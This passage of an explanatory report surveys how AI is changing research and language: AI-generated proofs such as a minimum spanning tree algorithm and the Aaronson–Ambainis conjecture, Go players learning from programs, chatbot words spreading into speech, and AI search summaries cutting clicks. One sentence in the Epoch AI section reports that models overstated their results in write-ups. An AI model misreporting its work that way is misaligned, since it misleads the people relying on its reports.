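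Fourie acknowledges that there is little evidence for this. Experiments in education support the idea that AI can improve people's work while weakening what they can do alone, but the prediction that scholars drift towards a model's first draft is untested. The issue matters most for people who are still learning to do research. Contaldi cites a 2026 study of American science and engineering dissertations, in which the share of abstracts containing AI-generated text rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 29% between January and May 2026. Graduates whose abstracts contained such text were less likely to stay in academia, though they may have been less committed to it from the start.

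Fourie advises writing one's own account first and using AI for the language afterwards. A researcher in Seoul could draft an argument in Korean and have a model translate it, which would keep nearly all the benefit and avoid most of the risk.

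## Where does AI now make discoveries that people then have to learn?

The share of AI-assisted papers doesn't measure how many discoveries AI made, because either a person or a model can write up the other's idea. Better evidence comes from board games and, since the autumn of 2026, from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In these fields, people can confirm discoveries they couldn't have made themselves.

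### Go and chess

Professional Go players were among the first experts to face programs better than themselves. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and other superhuman programs had appeared by the end of 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines how human play changed. It analyses 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

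Results of games can't show whether professionals as a group have improved, because every game still has a winner and a loser. The researchers therefore used KataGo, a superhuman program, as a judge:

quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's best move − win rate of the player's move).

If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97.

Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, the move that first departed from every recorded game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and the others by 0.60, which almost closed the gap. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so an improvement of 0.60 points per move would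 add up to about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

Players seem to have learned something general enough to use in unfamiliar positions without a program's help, though memorizing the programs' usual moves could explain some of the improvement. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. Players even responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's line of play.

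The timing suggests that AI was the cause, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out some other change in professional Go around 2016. Shin and colleagues also leave open whether trying new moves made the players better.

A Go player who studies with a program still has to work out why its moves are good. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract ideas directly from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers, z. Before it moves, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers looked for a second list, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

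v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation and z⁻ from a worse one. Such a v measures something that AlphaZero's plan tends to increase. It might be an idea that players already know, such as how active the pieces are, or one that has no name.

The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI program learn to play similar positions, and if it captured something present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. In one of the resulting chess puzzles, most players would use a rook to attack the exposed black king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen away and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

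Four leading grandmasters, including current and former world champions, tried chess puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried more puzzles. They found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions. With four participants, this is only a proof of concept, and practice at the puzzles may explain part of the improvement. Answers counted as correct if they matched the move AlphaZero would choose, so the experiment did not measure whether the grandmasters won more games.

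Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples. People can evidently learn from AI without reading AI-written text.

### The cheapest way to connect a network

AI finds better ways to play games whose rules people already know. In mathematics, it can settle questions that experts have failed to answer for decades.

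Suppose an engineer wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows the price of every possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects them all is called a minimum spanning tree. One simple method sorts the links by price, then adds each one in turn, cheapest first, unless its two towns are already connected. Sorting is the slow part. A million links take roughly 20 million comparisons to sort, and the number of comparisons per link grows with the network. A linear-time algorithm needs at most a fixed number of steps per link, however large the network is.

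Computer scientists had come extremely close to this by the early 2000s. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* recounts that they had a linear-time algorithm that made random choices. They could also check in linear time whether a given tree had the lowest total weight. Without random choices, the best proven time for finding that tree was proportional to m × α, where m is the number of links. Nobody could remove the factor α, although it grows so slowly that it is at most 4 for any network anyone could build.

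Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) present a long-sought algorithm in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. They write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify the argument carefully, then simplify and clarify it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes this statement in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* and adds that his wife Dana had spent about two years on the problem. In most AI-assisted papers, by contrast, people supply the ideas and a model improves the presentation.

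People mainly gained knowledge, since removing a factor of at most 4 makes little practical difference. They may even have had a linear-time algorithm already. Pettie and Ramachandran had earlier published an algorithm and proved it was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they couldn't determine how fast that was. If the new algorithm works only by comparing prices, as theirs does, theirs must also run in linear time.

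### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Quantum computers can solve some problems far faster than ordinary ones, but the best-known examples rely on a hidden pattern in the data. Shor's algorithm for factoring large numbers finds how often a sequence repeats. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis believed that some such structure was necessary. They expected quantum computers to have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data, and showed that this would follow from a conjecture about polynomials. Turturean (2026) proved that conjecture with AI in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*.

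The conjecture concerns functions that take a string of bits and return a bounded number, such as a probability. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the function's value when that bit flips, up to a constant. The degree, d, is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any one term. Turturean proves that some bit always has

influence ≥ c × variance^(5/2) / d⁶,

where c is a fixed constant. A function of low degree therefore can't vary much unless at least one bit matters.

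The degree has to appear in the formula because, in an election with a million and one voters, the result can be as uncertain as a coin toss even though a single vote almost never decides it. The theorem implies that such a function must have a high degree. A quantum algorithm that reads its data T times can't produce such a function if T is small, because its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T.

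An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, substitutes its value into the polynomial, and repeats until the result is nearly constant. Earlier bounds for general polynomials got exponentially worse as the degree d increased, so they didn't rule out the imitation taking far too long. At d = 100, d⁶ is 10¹², while 2^d is about 10³⁰.

The method is still impractical. For a quantum algorithm that reads its data 10 times, the proof guarantees an answer within 0.1 on 90% of inputs after at most about 7 × 10³⁴ reads. The result matters for the theory because this bound grows as a power of T, the number of times the quantum algorithm reads its data, instead of exponentially.

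David Turturean, of the startup Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and developed the software for the search. Copies of an unreleased Anthropic model searched the literature, proposed and tested ideas, and supervised one another. They wrote the first complete proof on the third day. Its bound was weaker than the final version's, with an exponent of 22 instead of 7 in the conjecture's original form. The models improved it after being asked to push further. A model also drafted the paper, which Turturean reviewed and edited.

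The models started from inequalities that mathematicians had published years earlier, and one essential step in the proof is a 2020s theorem by Agarwal and Ben-David. Human mathematicians also build on published work, so this reliance doesn't by itself show that the models were only summarizing it.

The central inequality in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) concerns certificates, which are sets of bits that settle a function's value for a given input. As far as Blanc, Docter and colleagues know, nobody had proved even the simplest case of it before, which is a good reason to call the result a discovery. The AI-produced paper also includes a counterexample to a conjecture that Lovett and Zhang had proposed as the main step towards a proof, so their plan would have failed as stated.

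These four computer scientists, from MIT and Stanford, had studied closely related problems before they received the AI's proof. They worked to understand it, with help from Anthropic's public models, and then wrote an explanation for others. They divided the argument into four main steps, connected each to earlier research, and accepted a weaker bound to make the ideas clearer.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) acknowledges that he is no longer an expert on the conjecture and does not yet understand the proof. He recommends the explanation by Blanc and colleagues to anyone who wants to learn the proof. A second paper, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026), appeared the same month.

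### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

Aaronson believed the proof before understanding it because human experts had gone through it and Lean had verified it. Lean is a programming language in which the theorem and its proof are written as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, and the code fails if there is a gap. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the author, whether that is a person or a model.

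This is a higher standard than journals normally apply. In 2019, two mathematicians announced a proof of the same conjecture and later withdrew it. Lean would have rejected that proof at the faulty step.

Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. If the code defined "influence" incorrectly, Lean could certify a true theorem about the wrong quantity. People still have to check that the definitions and final statement match what they meant to prove, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

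People also need to know which results Lean has checked. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, Lean checked the theorem about polynomials. The consequences for quantum computers rely on a 2014 paper by Aaronson and Ambainis, whose proofs people wrote and reviewed in the ordinary way.

People can also misunderstand what a theorem means even when it has a certificate. According to Aaronson, another computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the result had killed the dream of quantum supremacy. In fact it rules out one kind of speedup, which most experts already doubted was possible, and has no effect on Shor's algorithm. Formal checking would not have prevented this mistake, because the theorem was correct and the error was in interpreting its consequences.

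Experts also need to understand a result to know which of their other beliefs to change. In October 2026, OpenAI disproved the exponential-time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain logic puzzles must be. Researchers had proved that many other problems are hard if the hypothesis is true, and those proofs no longer show that the problems are hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that two computer scientists soon posted simpler proofs, and that OpenAI would work with three leading theorists to verify and study its own proof.

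Sometimes AI's answer contradicts what experts expected. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω steps, and many computer scientists were confident that ω was 2. OpenAI proved in November that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found it even more surprising that AI could prove any lower bound above 2, because he had expected that to be nearly as hard as the P versus NP problem. With results arriving every few days, he wonders whether people will ever have time to absorb them.

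### Testing whether authors understand their papers

Canonne (2026), in *TCS, AI, and the Adults in the Room*, asks fellow theorists to decide whether society pays them to create knowledge, spread it, train students or solve practical problems. The answer affects how much AI proofs threaten the profession, since models can increasingly supply theorems. But if the purpose is to have people who can explain and use theorems, a paper whose authors don't understand it is worth much less.

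STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027 that emphasize understanding. Its program committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Each author may submit at most five papers, and submissions appear publicly under their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

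The limit has not kept total submissions down. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, about twice as many as each of the previous two editions received. Like arXiv's monthly limit, the conference's limit does not prevent growth from many people submitting a few papers each. The video may be more useful, although an author could rehearse an explanation that a chatbot wrote.

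Understanding is harder to fake in a live conversation. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal by a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would then gain much less from producing more papers than they can explain. Hiring would also take longer, because someone on the committee would have to understand each paper well enough to ask good questions about it.

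### Where AI still struggles to discover

The famous proofs are a biased sample of what AI attempts, because companies announce successes more readily than failures. When OpenAI released a large batch of results in October, Aaronson was surprised that the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was missing and assumed the company had tried it.

Results are more mixed in tests that report failures. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated these results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could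 have invented it.

Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the group's own research. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

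GPT-6.2 Astra also produced the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, so general ability can't explain the difference between these results. The difference more likely comes from how easily a model can get feedback. A mathematical question has a precise statement, and a model can test an argument against it thousands of times at little expense. An experiment on a training method costs money and gives a noisy answer. No program can detect that a research report has missed the main point, and the model's own judgment is unreliable. If this is right, AI will make discoveries fastest in fields where results can be checked at little expense, which excludes much of science.

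Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of the same problem among people who use AI. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk.

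The hours saved are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI tools, so the figures deserve some caution. The growing backlog is more credible because reporting it does little to promote those tools. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. For example, a model can suggest a hundred possible drug targets in an afternoon, but a laboratory may need years to find out which are real.

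## Are people starting to write and speak like language models?

Go players improved by deliberately studying a program's moves. People who read AI-written text every day may learn from it without trying to. The most direct test is whether they pick up its vocabulary, because researchers know which words models overuse and can look for them in language that no model produced.

It is hard to tell from written text whether people are starting to write like language models, because a model may have written the text. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (Czuma, 2026) examines 146,239 press releases from members of Congress. The em dash without spaces around it, which chatbots often use and US press style avoids, more than doubled in frequency in 2025 after four stable years. The count can't show whether staff picked up the habit from chatbots, staff let chatbots write the releases, or new staff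 brought different habits after the 2024 election.

### The rise and fall of "delve"

The best-known AI word is "delve", which appeared in 0.46% of the publications in one large research database in 2022 and 4.3% in 2024, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). Nobody knows for certain why models used it so often. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) found no sign that the models' design or training data was responsible. They suspect the later training on people's ratings, but their experiment with human raters was inconclusive.

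In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of nearly 1.3 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. "Delve" and "intricate" began to fall around April 2024, soon after researchers had publicly identified such words as signs of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising.

The fall in the notorious words has at least four possible explanations. Authors may delete the words from AI drafts, choose drafts that don't contain them, or avoid them even in sentences they write themselves. Or they may be using newer models that produce fewer of them. Geng and Trotta think authors' choices were the main reason, because the fall began before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. They add that "significant" is too common to arouse suspicion, and that the paper identifying it as an AI word attracted much less attention.

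*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) covers all 14,262 papers from CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Per 10,000 words, "delve" rose from 0.07 uses in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23. Kosch and colleagues think newer models explain the fall of "delve" better than authors avoiding AI words, because those authors would have dropped more of the words. But authors may know only the most notorious ones, so the pattern fits both explanations.

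Tests of the models themselves are more informative. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had several GPT models edit human texts and found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for "delve" than earlier models did. Newer models therefore probably explain part of the later fall, though not its start.

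Experiments give mixed support to the idea that authors avoid AI words. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers who had been told to expect an AI detector copied from a chatbot about as much as other writers, and their style was no different. But they had less to lose than scientists publishing under their own names. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people who edited AI-written abstracts focused on the most visible weaknesses and rarely closed the wider gap in quality. An author who deletes "delve" and leaves the rest of the draft alone would be doing something similar.

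*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (2026) reports a recent decline in marker words in grants from two of three funding agencies, but concludes that its data can't distinguish between four possible explanations. Only one of them, that people avoid these words in sentences they write themselves, would mean that AI had changed how people write on their own.

### Words in unscripted speech

Speech is better evidence than writing, since people can't paste a chatbot's words into a live conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (2024) found that words typical of ChatGPT had become more common in talks at a machine-learning conference. Yakura and colleagues found a similar rise in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. But academics often speak from notes, which a chatbot may have written.

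Yakura and colleagues therefore turned to podcasts, starting with 1.4 million English-language episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept the 824,634 episodes in which software detected at least two speakers taking turns and a second program classified the speech as spontaneous. The second program was trained on human ratings based on hesitations, repetitions and corrections, and was about 90% accurate.

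For each AI word, they built a comparison from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, leaving out close synonyms. They weighted these words so that their combined frequency matched the AI word's frequency as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release. The weighted combination then predicts how often the AI word would have been used without ChatGPT. If it predicts that "delve" would appear in 5% of episodes and the word appears in 7.2%, the rise is 44%.

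That was the size of the rise in science and technology podcasts:

| Podcasts | "Delve", 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | "Delve", last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all subjects | +9% | −35% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 44% runs from 22% to 63%. The increase for education is less certain, and use of the word in sports podcasts fell by 7%. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if people picked up the word from AI text, since people who discuss science and technology probably read more of it.

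Other words rose along with "delve". Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common relative to their comparisons (13 clearly) and 8 became less common (2 clearly). At its peak, the typical word in this group was about 50% more common than predicted. The increases in "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have lasted.

The later fall of "delve" may also be a response to AI. Its use in speech dropped below the predicted level, but it should only have returned to that level if speakers had merely stopped hearing the word from chatbots. Newer models use "delve" less than people do, and speakers might have copied them, but other words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech. Speakers more likely began to avoid "delve" because it had come to sound like a chatbot.

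An independent study gives weaker support for the general finding. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) analysed 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022. Use of 20 AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average, weighted by the reliability of each word's count. Use of their synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", rose by about 3%, which could easily be chance.

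The results for single words were mixed. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, while "realm" and "crucial" fell. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from the larger study, but the increase was only from about 30 uses to about 50 and was not statistically significant. "Align" also rose, perhaps because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. Of the 20 words, 14 rose and 6 fell. If each word were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

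### Were speakers reading scripts, or were the words already rising?

Yakura and colleagues' screening removes most scripted speech but may not remove all of it. The program that detects spontaneity examines only about 12 minutes from the middle of each episode, and the average episode lasts 54 minutes. An episode counts if "delve" appears anywhere in it, so a host who reads out an AI-written introduction and then chats freely for an hour could contribute to the rise. Anderson and colleagues listened to a sample episode of each podcast before including it, but they too acknowledge that some scripted advertisements and prepared questions remain.

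They also point out that many AI words were becoming more common before 2022, so models may have learned words that were already spreading and then sped up their spread. Yakura and colleagues tested for this by treating each of 28 earlier months as if it were ChatGPT's release date. For the words most characteristic of AI, the average change in growth was close to zero at those dates (0.0004 on their scale), compared with 0.033 at the real date, so an earlier trend is unlikely to explain the acceleration. Something else that happened in late 2022 could still be responsible, but it would have had to promote the same words that ChatGPT tends to use.

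Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids both problems. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

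The experiment shows that people can pick up a word from a chatbot and use it in their own speech, at least for a few minutes. It took place in one session, so it can't show whether anyone still preferred "mug" a week later. It also involved everyday words the players already knew.

People pick up words from language models much as they do from one another. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users adapted to the model's style about as much as they would to another person's. The model adapted to its users far more. But hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so even ordinary imitation could spread a model's style widely.

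### Is everyone's style converging?

If people all learned from the same few models, their writing might become more alike. The evidence for this is weak so far. Kosch and colleagues found that the vocabulary of CHI papers became more varied after ChatGPT's release. Papers shared more four-word phrases from 2021 to 2025, but that rise began before authors could have used ChatGPT and had disappeared by 2026.

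*Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026) withdraws its author's earlier claim that AI had narrowed the language of conservatives on Reddit more than that of progressives. The original measure was affected by comment length. A corrected analysis of six million comments found no such narrowing and no particular change when ChatGPT came out.

Averages could hide people who are changing in opposite directions. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, looked for such differences in messages on Discord, a chat platform, and in computer-science papers on arXiv, all from 2021 to 2024. They trained an older model, GPT-2, only on text from before 2022 and compared it with the newer Llama 3. For each text, they calculated

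gap = GPT-2's surprise per character − Llama 3's surprise per character,

where surprise is the training penalty, −ln p. A large gap means that the newer model finds the text much easier to predict, which Doshi and Li treat as a sign of AI-like style.

By mid-2023, the average gap had risen by 23% on Discord and 15% in the papers. It then fell by 18% and 12% from those peaks, which brought both almost back to where they started. Doshi and Li also sorted 2,100 Discord authors by how their writing had changed since ChatGPT's release:

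- 18% had become more like AI in style ("Adopters").
- 21% had kept their distance from it or moved further away ("Resistors").
- 41% had changed moderately in style while writing more about AI ("Pragmatists").

The remaining fifth fitted no group. The group names suggest deliberate choices that the data can't show, since someone who has never read AI text could also count as a "Resistor". The gap is also an uncertain measure of style. New slang and subjects can make a text harder for GPT-2 to predict than for Llama 3, whoever wrote it. Topics that emerged after Llama 3's training data ends are harder for it too, so the gap could shrink without anyone avoiding AI style.

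*Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, reports an experiment in which people deliberately tried to avoid sounding like a language model. Each participant edited a news article to make it read as more clearly human, then passed it to the next participant. They were competing with a simulated language model that had incorporated earlier participants' editing strategies, so a strategy that worked once might not work again.

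No chain of editors ran out of new ways to differ within the planned number of rounds. But the participants judged their own success, so the experiment doesn't show that readers would have recognized the texts as human. Vocabulary also narrowed steadily as the articles passed from person to person, while sentence complexity showed no comparable change. People trying not to sound like a machine may simply give up words. This is also a form of influence, because the words they stop using depend on how the model writes.

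### From wording to opinions

Borrowing a few words from AI does little harm if people still say what they mean. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI also changes what people argue. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Of these 55, 27 had the chatbot generate much of the text, and the other 28 used it lightly or not at all.

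The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than in the group without a chatbot. For example, if 30% of the essays in the group without a chatbot were neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with their essays as the other writers were with theirs. Light users' essays resembled those written without AI.

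The researchers assigned access to the chatbot at random, but participants decided how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the group without a chatbot, the increase in neutral essays across all 55 people with access would be about 34%, and a study of 100 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

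Abdulhai and colleagues' second test avoids the problem by starting from finished drafts. The drafts came from 86 students who wrote essays about self-driving cars in 2021 and revised them after an expert commented. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models with various instructions, including one to correct only the grammar. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that mostly went in the same direction.

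One student wrote that the drawbacks of self-driving cars currently outweighed the benefits, so "perhaps America is not ready". When asked only to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku deleted "perhaps", which turned a tentative doubt into a firm statement. It also added a condition the student had never proposed, that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently enough to gain their advantages.

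Such examples are better evidence of altered meaning than the study's overall measurements, which rely on numerical distances between texts. Rewording can increase those distances even if the argument stays the same. The expert's comments may also have led the models to change more than grammar, though the models drifted further without them. All three models were small and inexpensive, and stronger ones may be better at following an instruction to edit only grammar.

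An altered conclusion is harder to notice than a word like "delve". An author who checks an edited essay for AI-sounding phrases may approve it without realizing that its argument has changed. But a model produced or rewrote the text in both tests, so neither shows that the writers changed their minds.

Other experiments examine the sentences that people write themselves. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants also wrote about topics an AI assistant had suggested in passages where they hadn't accepted its text. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI suggestion moved closer to its wording, structure and sentiment, but their overall meaning did not shift as consistently. The effect was strongest when the AI gave a complete answer instead of an outline.

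The best evidence that a writing assistant's influence on opinions can outlast the writing task comes from an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, described by Kosch and colleagues. The researchers gave 1,506 people an assistant that favoured one side of a debate, and it changed both what they wrote and what they later said they believed. Because the bias was deliberate, the experiment shows that people can absorb opinions from a writing assistant, but not how often this happens with ordinary chatbots.

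## Do people consult AI answers instead of the sources behind them?

People open fewer web pages when AI gives them an answer. In a randomized experiment, an AI summary at the top of Google's search results reduced visits to other websites by 38% on the searches where it appeared. It is less clear how much this has reduced reading of primary sources, because many people rarely opened sources before AI, and the pages they did open were often summaries.

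### How many people ask AI for information

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. 49% used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. About four in ten used chatbots to search for information. Half of adults under 50 did so, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over.

Even more people, 60%, said they read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results, and another 10% weren't sure. So at least 11% of adults must read AI answers without using a chatbot. Many of them never decided to ask an AI, because the summary appeared when they searched as usual.

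News is a less common use. In the same survey, from February 2026, 13% said they got news from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that 25% did so at least rarely in August 2025. These figures don't show a decline, because Pew asked different questions. Only 9% said "often" or "sometimes" in August, and people who had tried it once or twice may not have thought of it as one of their uses in February.

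Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, found that 10% of respondents worldwide used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. According to Press Gazette, the same data show no rise in Britain or the United States.

These surveys don't show how often a chatbot takes the place of a source. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft a letter isn't replacing a source, and someone who asks it to explain an article may also be reading the article. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the most common use among people who got news from chatbots was asking follow-up questions (42%), though 35% used them to get the latest news. The heaviest news readers were also the most likely to use chatbots for news, at 18%, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Many of them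 are probably adding a chatbot to what they already read.

The Reuters Institute also asked how often people click through to the original story. Only 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. But these are shares of all respondents, and only 9% used chatbots for news in the 27 countries where it asked. About four in ten of those users therefore say they always or often click through. People may also overstate how often they do, since checking the source seems responsible.

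### What people do when Google shows an AI summary

Google's AI summaries, called AI Overviews, list some of the pages they draw on. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google search pages. When a page had no overview, people clicked a search result on 15% of visits. When it had one, they clicked a search result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the overview on only about 1%. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an overview (26%) than after a page without one (16%).

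The researchers collected the search pages in April, so they may have misjudged what some people saw in March. Random mistakes of this kind would make the difference look smaller than it was.

Overviews may also appear more often on searches that need fewer clicks anyway, which is harder to rule out. Someone who types "how many ounces in a pound" wants one number, and may find it on the search page with or without AI. Chapekis and colleagues still found fewer clicks with overviews after adjusting for each person's habits, the length of the query, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. In their model, the odds of a click on a plain four-word query with an overview are about 55% of the odds without one. But the features of wording they adjusted for are weak indicators of how easy a question is to answer.

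Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, hid Google's AI overviews from randomly chosen users. Early in 2026, they had 1,065 Americans install a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it averaged 0.38 clicks per search on unpaid links to other websites, compared with 0.61 for people from whom it was hidden. On searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the overview is the likely cause of the difference.

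Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches, so they removed roughly ten clicks per hundred searches overall (0.42 × 23). People didn't make up for this by searching more. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) reports that a second randomized experiment, by Wang and colleagues, also found a drop of about 40% in clicks on searches with an overview.

The relative drop is smaller than the 47% drop in Pew's browsing data (from 15% to 8%). That fits the suspicion that overviews tend to appear on questions that need fewer clicks, although the studies' samples and dates also differ. Agarwal and Sen's participants were active users of desktop Chrome, so their results may not hold for phones.

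Agarwal and Sen, in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, report a 39.8% drop in clicks. People who clicked after seeing an overview spent about as long on the site as people who hadn't seen one. If overviews only prevented careless glances at websites, the remaining visits should have been longer. The two groups were also about equally satisfied with their searches.

A third group in the experiment had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for all their searches. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the requirement. Those who stayed clicked on far fewer websites. They were presumably the people most comfortable with AI, so the result can't show what would happen if everyone had to search this way.

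### Do people leave ChatGPT to visit a website?

*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses browsing records from desktop computers in American households between October 2024 and July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from ChatGPT to an outside website, compared with 9.6% of those that used Google.

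The comparison exaggerates how often ChatGPT replaces a source. A person who asks it to shorten an email has no source to open afterwards, and the records don't include what people asked. The records also miss some visits to sources, such as when someone copies a web address into a new window.

Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo are a better sign of replacement, because they show what people stopped doing. Shi and colleagues compared households that started using ChatGPT with households that started later. The new users' searches rose briefly, then fell by about 39% of their earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. But households choose when to start, so the fall may have another cause. For example, a student might start using ChatGPT during a busy term, when they are already searching a lot, and search less once the term ends, regardless of ChatGPT.

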